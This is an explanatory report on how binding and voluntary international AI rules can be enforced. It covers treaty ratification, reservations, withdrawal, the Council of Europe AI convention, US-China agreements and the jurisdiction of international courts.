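# Enforcing binding international AI rules when states and developers can opt out

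## What binding, voluntary and enforceable mean for AI rules

International AI rules are the treaties, recommendations, codes and summit agreements through which governments try to set common standards for building and using artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental text on AI in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies based its own AI principles on it. In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation on AI ethics that 193 countries have signed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 AI documents that supranational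 bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. Most are recommendations, guidelines or statements of principle, and the only regulation among them, the EU AI Act, is the law of a single bloc.

There is no world legislature, and a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. A rule can therefore be legally binding without reaching the developers whose conduct it is meant to change. Suppose forty states ratified a treaty under which no company may train an AI model above a set amount of compute (the processing power used to train or run a model) without a safety test. If none of those states is home to a company that trains models that large, the treaty would be binding and every party would comply from the first day, but the number of untested models would not change.

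### Binding, voluntary, precise, enforceable

A rule is binding on a state or company that has a legal duty to follow it. For a state, the duty usually comes from a treaty, a written agreement between states (or between states and international organisations) that has force in international law. The full duty begins only once the state has ratified the treaty, a formal act of consent that follows signature, and enough states have ratified it for it to enter into force. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party to it, and any other state is a non-party with no duties under it.

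"Voluntary" is more ambiguous, because people use it about two decisions, whether to join and whether to comply. A state can choose whether to join a treaty, but once it joins, it is legally bound to comply. With a voluntary code, such as the one that the G7 group of rich democracies published for AI developers in 2023, both decisions are optional. A company may ignore the code from the start, or follow it for a year and stop, without breaking any law, although lying about following it might break consumer-protection law. Asking whether AI rules should be "binding or voluntary" is therefore misleading, because joining even a binding treaty is voluntary.

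A rule is enforceable when somebody can impose a consequence that leaves whoever breaks it worse off than if they had complied. If a rule-breaker stands to gain *g*, the penalty is *s*, and *p* is the chance that the penalty is imposed, the condition is roughly *p* × *s* > *g*. A modest fine that is always collected may therefore meet the condition when a huge fine that is never collected does not. The condition does not depend on legal status, so losing customers, chips or an ally's cooperation counts as a penalty in the same way as losing a court case.

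A rule is precise when an outsider could tell whether somebody had broken it. AI policy has examples of legal force, precision and consequences each existing more or less alone, though people often talk as if the three always came together.

The Council of Europe convention legally binds states that ratify it, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that no signatory had done so by March 2026. Its text is technology-neutral and focuses on democracy, human rights and the rule of law rather than on technical features of models, so two governments could comply in very different ways. States can also opt out of parts of it, and no court or fines enforce it.

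A promise can be precise without being legally binding or enforceable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in France. It is easy to check whether a company published one by then, but no law required it to, and the promise came with no penalty.

American controls on AI chips come close to being an example of consequences without the rest. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The controls are detailed and binding for American exporters. For China they are only a penalty, because it has not accepted them as a duty and they set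 no standard of conduct it could meet to regain access. It is unclear how severe the penalty is, since Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200 while China tries to build its own chips, and withholding chips has little effect if China can do without them.

### Two levels of opting out

An opt-out is any lawful way to avoid a rule. A government can decline to join a treaty, exclude part of it when it joins, or leave later. A court that applied the treaty correctly would not find a violation in any of these cases.

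Companies opt out differently from states because they are not parties to treaties. A treaty affects a company only through a state that joins it and then passes and applies a domestic law. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations also address governments, though UNESCO's includes some ethical guidance for private firms. EU regulations are unusual in binding companies directly, including foreign ones that operate in the EU market. A developer can decline to sign a code for companies, or try to avoid a national law by moving the work to another country. Moving a headquarters is slow and expensive, but moving a training run may not be, since companies rent compute across borders. Presumably for this reason, the chip restrictions that Washington announced in November 2026 covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent capacity.

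The choices of states and developers affect each other. A state that stays outside a treaty leaves every developer on its territory free of the treaty's rules, including developers that might have accepted them. If a state joins, some AI development may move to a neighbouring state that did not. A developer can follow a voluntary code that its own government dislikes, but the code then holds only for as long as the developer is willing to follow it.

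### Why two states matter most

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are based in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). Exceptions include Mistral, which is French, and Google's DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

The number of parties is a poor measure of an AI treaty, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover more frontier development than a treaty among all other states. Two governments should be able to bargain more easily than two hundred. But each also has something close to a veto, since no coalition of other states can make up for its absence. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, applies this point to Britain's plans for the G20, arguing that Britain can lead but needs the United States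 and China on board.

The US and Chinese governments have taken different public positions on AI. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, paid a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Before their talks on September 24, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Xi used the visit to urge safeguards (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, then wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It is hard to know how much weight to put on China's position, because a government can safely favour rules that it expects its rival to block.

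### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The September visit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government can alert the other to AI incidents. The two governments published separate accounts, which differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

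Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. So if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing kept quiet, American officials could complain but could not point to a published duty that Beijing had broken.

The November follow-up mainly added topics for discussion rather than obligations. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, and that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders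 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

The most concrete result was an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but even its scope is unclear. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military actions and operations, a much smaller set. A drone strike on a single vehicle might count as the first but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

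The channel still has some value. Both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, so they have a reason to use it even without the threat of a penalty. Some analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) saw value in the working-level contacts for much the same reason. But this motive applies only where both sides gain from talking, and it gives neither government a reason to hold back a model it wants to build.

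### The wider set of instruments

On November 30, 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out this call. Burnham hopes to turn it into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

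The G20 is a sensible venue because both the United States and China belong to it. However, its existing AI principles carry no legal obligation, and a compact in the same form would carry none either. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports. A compact would also be hard to make precise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, governments could agree to require independent checks long before anyone could say what a system should have to do to pass one.

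The United Nations has built institutions for advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Of these efforts, only the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a 2023 code of conduct, is aimed mainly at developers, and it relies on voluntary company reports.

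The table gives the position as of December 2026, with earlier dates where they apply.

| Instrument or process | Who takes part | Does it bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States inside and outside Europe, and the EU; signatories include the UK, Canada and Japan | Yes, for parties once in force; no ratifications as of March 2026 | Discussion among the parties; no court or fine |
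| OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts | Governments; 193 countries in UNESCO's case | No | Criticism at most |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments; developers that choose to report | No | Criticism at most |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No; it gives advice | No rule to breach |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states, with companies and civil society | No; it is a forum | No rule to breach |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join | China's 2025 proposal set no binding limits on developers | No penalty in the 2025 proposal |
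| US-China dialogue, incident channel and military understanding | The two governments | Political commitments, not a treaty | No stated penalty |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree in 2027 | Still a proposal; G20 texts normally do not bind | Not settled |

### The steps that enforcement needs

If a developer skips a test required by the imaginary treaty on safety tests, the treaty can be enforced only if some party had a duty under it. The developer's home state, or another state with power over the work, must therefore have joined the treaty without excluding the relevant part. Some body must also have jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a case against that party about that matter. Somebody must then prove that the training run took place, that it was large enough for the rule to apply and that no proper test came before it. A consequence must follow, and it must outweigh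 whatever the developer or its government gained. Because the treaty's duty falls on the state while the company does the training, somebody must also have power over the company itself, through its home government, its customers or its supply of chips.

A breach is penalized only if all five steps hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of breaches would be penalized (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The penalty would then have to be about three times the gain from cheating to deter a developer that weighed only the expected penalty against that gain.

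## How states join, limit and leave a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules on how states give, limit and withdraw their consent to a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty imposes no duties on a state outside it unless that state agrees to them.

### Exceptions to consent

International law has a few narrow exceptions to this rule. None of them goes far towards regulating frontier AI.

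Custom is the broadest exception to the rule that a treaty binds only the states that join it. When states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required, it binds all states except those that objected persistently while the custom was forming. The United States, for example, has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but accepts much of it as custom. States also have an old customary duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, which might cover some AI accidents. But governments have no settled practice of testing or limiting frontier models, and if one began to form, the United States or China could avoid being bound by objecting early and persistently.

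Peremptory norms are the few rules that no treaty can override, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. They apply whatever tools a government uses, so genocide committed with the help of AI would still be illegal. They don't cover how a company should train or test a model.

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, because members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. It has occasionally used this power to make general rules. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This is probably the closest precedent for imposing AI rules on states that never agreed to them. However, the Council could not impose such rules on the United States or China, the two governments that matter most for AI, because each can veto its resolutions.

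### From signature to entry into force

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is bound only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and only until it makes clear that it will not ratify. In 2000 the United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In 2002 the United States told the UN that it did not intend to become a party, which ended this duty.

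Ratifying a treaty is harder than signing one because it often requires domestic approval. An American president can sign a treaty alone but needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

Since September 2024, the Council of Europe's AI convention has lacked the ratifications it needs to enter into force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council (Council of Europe, 2024). It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

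The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council members. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it had 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. That ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May, is the European Union's. It counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council member. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council members. The Council of Europe's website already lists the EU as a party, but the convention's duties will not apply even to the EU until those ratifications are made.

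Some web pages wrongly report that the convention took effect in 2025. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives the date as 1 November 2025 and names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch list shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed in its own name.

The United States has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but China has not and currently cannot. Only Council members, the EU and the other states that helped to draft the convention may sign it. Once it is in force, the Council can invite other states, but only if every existing party agrees. These rules make the convention poorly suited to an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

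### The choice over private companies

A state can also join a treaty but limit what it accepts, usually by making a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they would defeat its purpose. States also make declarations, which typically explain how they read a treaty or plan to apply it.

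The AI convention formally permits only one reservation, which lets federal states adjust their duties to the division of power between central and regional government. It doesn't need many reservations because the drafters put the most important opt-out in the main text.

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For all other private AI activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

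The second method still imposes a legal duty, but a government can meet it by doing very little. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report that a party need not pass new laws and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could presumably cite safety pledges its AI companies had already made. If a company later dropped its pledge, the government would have to find some other measure.

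Earlier drafts of the convention were stronger. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares the published versions and shows that the first drafts covered AI systems run by either public or private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review. The negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies in the July 2023 draft.

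Most accounts attribute the final compromise to American pressure. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's note on the January 2024 talks, describes an American-led effort to limit the treaty to public bodies. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom joined the United States in threatening not to sign if it applied to private companies. They wanted governments to be able to opt their companies in, while the EU wanted coverage by default with a right to opt out. The EU's version would have put a time limit on the opt-out, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*

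SIIA, a US software trade group, warned in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) that giving the Council authority over private AI development would constrain US lawmakers and could expose American firms to discrimination by European states.

Javadi argues in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* that, without this flexibility, the United States might have left the talks. That seems plausible given the reported threats, but it is hard to check because the Council keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential. When Stoyanova asked its secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it refused. According to the National Law Review, Germany, France, Spain and several other European countries preferred a weaker text with more signatories to an ambitious one with fewer, so the EU was not simply overruled.

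The Council's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention to them in full. The three declarations on the Dutch list show how far apart the results can be. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be. (It also excluded its Russian-occupied territory until it regains control there.)

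The EU chose full application, but through its existing AI Act and only for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Its declaration therefore adds little to what those companies already had to do. The declaration's main effect is that the EU would have a duty to the other parties, under international law, to apply the convention to these companies. It would have to amend its declaration or leave the convention before it could lawfully stop.

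The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel have not filed declarations, which they would have to do when they ratify. Stoyanova finds the two methods hard to tell apart in practice, since even a state that chooses full application has wide discretion over how to carry it out. But such a state at least accepts the convention's specific duties, on matters such as documentation and complaints, as the standard for its companies.

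### Security, defence and research

Other limits apply to every party automatically. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out, although other international law still applies to those activities. If a system has both military and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones.

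For frontier AI, the exemption for research may matter more. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not normally apply while a company trained a model more capable than any before it. According to the explanatory report, once a model is available for use, its design and development should in principle comply too. That might help people harmed by a released model, but it would do little about a model that was dangerous before release.

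Like the United States, the European Commission wanted these exemptions. According to the National Law Review, it asked for exemptions covering security, defence and research, partly to match the EU AI Act. So even governments that wanted to bind companies were reluctant to bind their own armies and intelligence services.

### How aviation handles differences

International aviation has a more transparent way for states to depart from common rules. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets detailed standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft airworthiness. Article 38 lets a state deviate from a standard it finds impracticable, but the state must immediately tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO then informs the other members.

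An aviation standard applies to a state unless it reports a specific difference, which is the reverse of the default that the United States wanted for the AI convention. Suppose an AI treaty worked like the aviation system and had a standard that developers must test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A state that required tests only above 10²⁷ would have to report that threshold, so everyone would know which models were not being tested. Ukraine's declaration lacks the detail that other governments would need to make such a comparison.

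Deviating from aviation standards also has practical consequences. States need not recognise each other's pilot and aircraft certificates if these fall below the minimum standards, and an aircraft that falls short may need permission to enter another country's airspace. By contrast, a party to the AI convention loses nothing by choosing the weaker method for its companies. The aviation model would be harder to copy for AI than it might seem, because it needs standards precise enough for a state to say how it differs from them, and "promote reliability" is too vague for that.

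### The right to leave

A state that has joined a treaty can usually leave. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, it may do so as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, the default under Article 56 is that states cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party to the AI convention can leave at any time without giving a reason, and its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

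Article 62 also lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but the exception is deliberately narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. Hungary made a version of this argument at the International Court of Justice to leave a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, citing changes in politics, economics and environmental knowledge. The court rejected it in 1997.

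AI changes fast enough that governments may be tempted to invoke Article 62. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a likely case would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators would probably foresee this, and Finke's proposal includes an exit clause for it. If the negotiators had planned for the change, a government would find it hard to argue later that it was unforeseen.

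A state that leaves a treaty normally remains responsible for what it did before it left. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves rights and duties that arose while the treaty applied, unless the parties agree otherwise. If a state broke a cap on AI training in March and left in September, it would still be responsible for the March breach. But it could lawfully repeat the training run in October, and it would still have the model it trained in March.

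### North Korea and the International Criminal Court

Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain the events. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

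In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty, and argued that it had to wait only the one remaining day of its notice period. Many governments have never accepted this withdrawal as valid, and the United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty. After North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty. The Council could do this because North Korea was a UN member, whether or not its withdrawal under Article X was valid.

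The legal argument therefore had little effect on whether North Korea built a bomb. But the notice requirement was of some use in 1993, when it gave the United States three months to negotiate and North Korea a chance to change its mind.

A state must give a year's notice to leave the International Criminal Court. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. South Africa and The Gambia gave notice in 2016 but cancelled it before it took effect. South Africa did so after a domestic court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval. Hungary gave notice in June 2025. That September, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving immediately, although the court's statute doesn't allow that.

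The case of Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, tests whether leaving a treaty can protect a leader from prosecution for earlier acts. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of killings in Duterte's "war on drugs" in February 2018, and his government gave notice of withdrawal a month later. The charges cover killings before the withdrawal took effect in March 2019. But judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021, and Duterte's lawyers argued that the court had lost jurisdiction over the case by then.

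Under Article 127 of the court's statute, withdrawal does not affect any matter already "under consideration". In October 2025 the court's pre-trial judges held that the preliminary examination met this test, and Duterte's lawyers appealed. On the judges' reasoning, a government cannot avoid the court's jurisdiction by withdrawing after the prosecutor has begun a preliminary examination. It might still avoid it by withdrawing before anyone notices the crime. The same rule in an AI treaty would leave a serious gap, because outsiders may learn about a dangerous training run only long afterwards.

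Duterte's arrest also depended on politics. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 under his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who had fallen out with the Duterte family. If a loyal successor had been in office, the International Criminal Court would probably not have gained custody of him, even though its legal claim would have been the same.

### Exit terms for an agreement to limit AI

Finke examines what an exit clause should look like in a much stricter agreement than any that exists today. He assumes that China and NATO members agree to cap the compute used for training, while a few weaker states stay outside. He also assumes that members cannot remotely switch off each other's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is damage to a state's reputation.

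Finke surveys arms control and environmental treaties for precedents. None lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its goal. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. The table summarises the treaties' terms and corrects the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Finke gives as six months but Article X sets at three.

| Treaty | Notice required to leave | What has happened |
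|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced withdrawal; others dispute it |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | No withdrawals |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | One year, after an initial four years | No withdrawals |
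| START (1991) | Six months | A later treaty replaced it |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after an initial three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | No withdrawals; no nuclear-armed state joined |

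Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members could extend by two years. During the five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap, subject to the members' agreement. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. Members would want to be free of the cap before this country could catch up. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre was 12 months, but developers had completed one frontier facility in about four. If the notice period were longer than four months, a member could still be bound by the cap when its new rival was ready to start training.

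A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten had longer periods. The figure depends heavily on a single fast construction project. Finke acknowledges that construction could get faster, which would point to an even shorter period, and that good monitoring of chips could warn members earlier and so allow a longer one.

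Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outside state could realistically build frontier AI. He cites disputes over withdrawals from the nuclear and missile treaties, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The naval example is weak support for prohibiting exit, because that treaty let states leave after a fixed term, and Japan did. It better supports delaying exit.

### Do exit rights strengthen or weaken a treaty?

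The case for exit rights is that they make governments more willing to join and to accept strict rules. This matters especially for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits could change within a year or two. A government might accept a cap for five years but refuse one it could never leave. Exit rights may also reduce secret cheating, because a government that wants to resume training can give notice, which at least warns the others. Without a legal way out, it might start in secret.

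The case against letting states withdraw is that they can leave just when the treaty begins to constrain them. If the United States could drop a cap on training as soon as American companies were ready to train a much better model, China would have little reason to hold back. Each government might then prepare from the first day for the other to leave, and the agreement would do little to slow the race.

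The record in the table gives some support to both sides. Most states never use their exit rights, so these rights do not generally cause treaties to collapse. But this may partly be because states can often break a treaty with so few consequences that they don't need to leave it. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, months after the deadline. The few states that did leave also include some that their treaties most needed, such as the United States for missile defence and Japan for naval limits. The average rate of withdrawal is therefore not very reassuring for an AI agreement that depends on two governments.

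How much an exit right weakens an AI agreement probably depends on how quickly the remaining members could respond. If the United States gave four months' notice, China could give its own within days, so neither would be free of the treaty much earlier than the other, and both could spend the four months preparing. But if American companies had far more chips ready, they would pull ahead as soon as the cap ended, because China could not build enough chips in four months to match them. China would then have good reason to demand a longer notice period, while the United States, worried about a rival outside the agreement, might insist on a shorter one.

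## When an international court could hear a case about AI

An international court may still be able to hear a case against a state that stays outside an AI treaty, because the state may have accepted the court's jurisdiction for other reasons, sometimes decades earlier. But the court could usually decide only much narrower questions than whether someone had broken the AI treaty.

Suppose a treaty bans using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company in a state that has not joined (the home state) trains one with 10²⁷. Running on servers in the home state, the model breaks into hospital networks in a state that has joined (the injured state), and patients die. Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty of roughly this kind in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The draft's cap was much stricter, at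 10²¹ operations, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

### Suing the home state

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main UN court, hears only disputes between states, so the injured state could in principle sue the home state there, but not the company. The injured state would have to show that the home state had consented to the case through a special agreement, a treaty or the court's "optional clause".

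Two states can make a special agreement to send an existing dispute to the court, as Hungary and Slovakia did with the Danube dams. They can also agree to send it to arbitration. The closest precedent for the hospital case is probably an arbitration over a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. Canada agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held it responsible for the smelter's conduct and required controls on the fumes. So a government may have to answer for harm that a private company on its territory causes abroad. But Canada could have refused to arbitrate, and the home state in the hospital case could also refuse.

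Many treaties contain a clause that lets any party take a dispute about the treaty to the ICJ. The Gambia used the clause in the Genocide Convention to sue Myanmar in 2019. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no such clause. The drafters of another AI treaty could include one, but it would not help against a developer's home state that never joined. The state bringing the case and the home state might both belong to some other treaty with a clause, such as an old treaty of friendship and trade, but the court could then rule only on breaches of that treaty.

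The optional clause gives the injured state its best chance of getting a hearing. Under Article 36(2) of the court's statute, a state can accept jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. More than 70 states have accepted it this way. If both the home state and the injured state were among them, the injured state could sue under customary law, even though the home state had never joined the AI treaty. The injured state would argue that the home state had failed to show "due diligence", meaning reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries.

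The case would be about the harm to the hospitals, not the training run. Customary international law does not limit training runs, so the injured state would probably have no claim if the model had harmed nobody. The judges might treat the treaty's limit as evidence of what a careful government does, but they could not hold the home state to it, because the treaty does not bind that state.

States can also attach reservations to their acceptance, and a defendant may rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. France lost a case against Norway over unpaid loans in 1957 because France had excluded any matter that it considered domestic, and Norway invoked that exclusion. Britain excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises also accept jurisdiction and take part. A government that feared a lawsuit over AI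 could write a similar exclusion for frontier models. Many states, including Britain, have reserved the right to change their terms with immediate effect, so the home state might have time to add one between the attack on the hospitals and the filing of a case.

### Suing a state that helped

If the ICJ has no jurisdiction over the home state, the injured state might instead sue a country that has accepted the court's jurisdiction, such as the one that supplied the chips. That claim would face the obstacle set out in the Monetary Gold case of 1954. In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war, Italy claimed the gold as compensation because Albania had nationalised the bank, which was mostly Italian-owned. Italy sued France, Britain and the United States, which were responsible for distributing the gold. All three had consented to the court's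 jurisdiction, but the court refused to decide the claim because it would first have had to rule that Albania, which had not consented, had wronged Italy.

The rule applies only when the absent state's conduct is the very subject of the decision. In 1995 the court declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia on East Timor's seabed, because it could not judge Australia without ruling on Indonesia's presence in East Timor. But in 1992 it let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining on land that Australia had administered jointly with Britain and New Zealand, because it could assess Australia's conduct without first ruling on theirs.

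The injured state's chances against the chip supplier would therefore depend on how the AI treaty defined the supplier's duty. If the injured state claimed that the supplier had helped the home state neglect its duty of care, the court would first have to find that the home state had neglected it, and the case would probably fail. If the treaty instead prohibited members from exporting chips to any uninspected data centre, the court could rule on the supplier's exports alone. This is a good reason for a treaty to specify what members may supply, rather than impose a general duty not to assist others' violations.

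### Prosecuting the company's executives

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people without their home state's consent if the crime took place on the territory of a member state. It can also try nationals of member states for crimes committed anywhere. The UN Security Council can refer other situations to it, as it did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

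The ICC can have jurisdiction over a crime even if only part of it takes place on a party's territory. In 2018 the court's judges held that it had jurisdiction over the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-party, to Bangladesh, a party, because crossing the border was part of the crime. By the same reasoning, it might have jurisdiction over someone in the home state who used an AI model to attack hospitals in the injured state, provided that the injured state had joined the ICC as well as the AI treaty.

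The hospital case would meet the ICC's location requirement but fail because of its subject. The court can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and the prosecutor normally has to prove intent and knowledge. Neither exceeding a compute limit nor carelessly releasing a dangerous model is one of these crimes. The prosecutor might have a case if an executive had knowingly supplied the model to an army for use in attacking hospitals.

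Even then, the defendant would be the executive and not the company, because the court's statute covers only human beings. France proposed including companies during the 1998 negotiations, but many countries' criminal law did not cover companies, and the negotiators dropped the idea. International courts can try companies, though. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN helped set up to try a political assassination, fined a Lebanese media company €6,000 for contempt of court.

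Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC must also leave a case to any state, including a non-party, that has jurisdiction and is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. If the home state genuinely investigated the executive, the ICC could not take over, even if the investigation ended without charges. The ICC could take the case if the home state did nothing or held a sham trial to protect the executive.

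### Arbitration without the defendant

A state that joins the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea consents in advance to binding rulings on most disputes about the convention. It may choose among several courts and tribunals, but if the two sides have not chosen the same one, the dispute goes to arbitration. If the defendant refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can do so. The arbitrators can then proceed without the defendant, but they must still confirm that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded.

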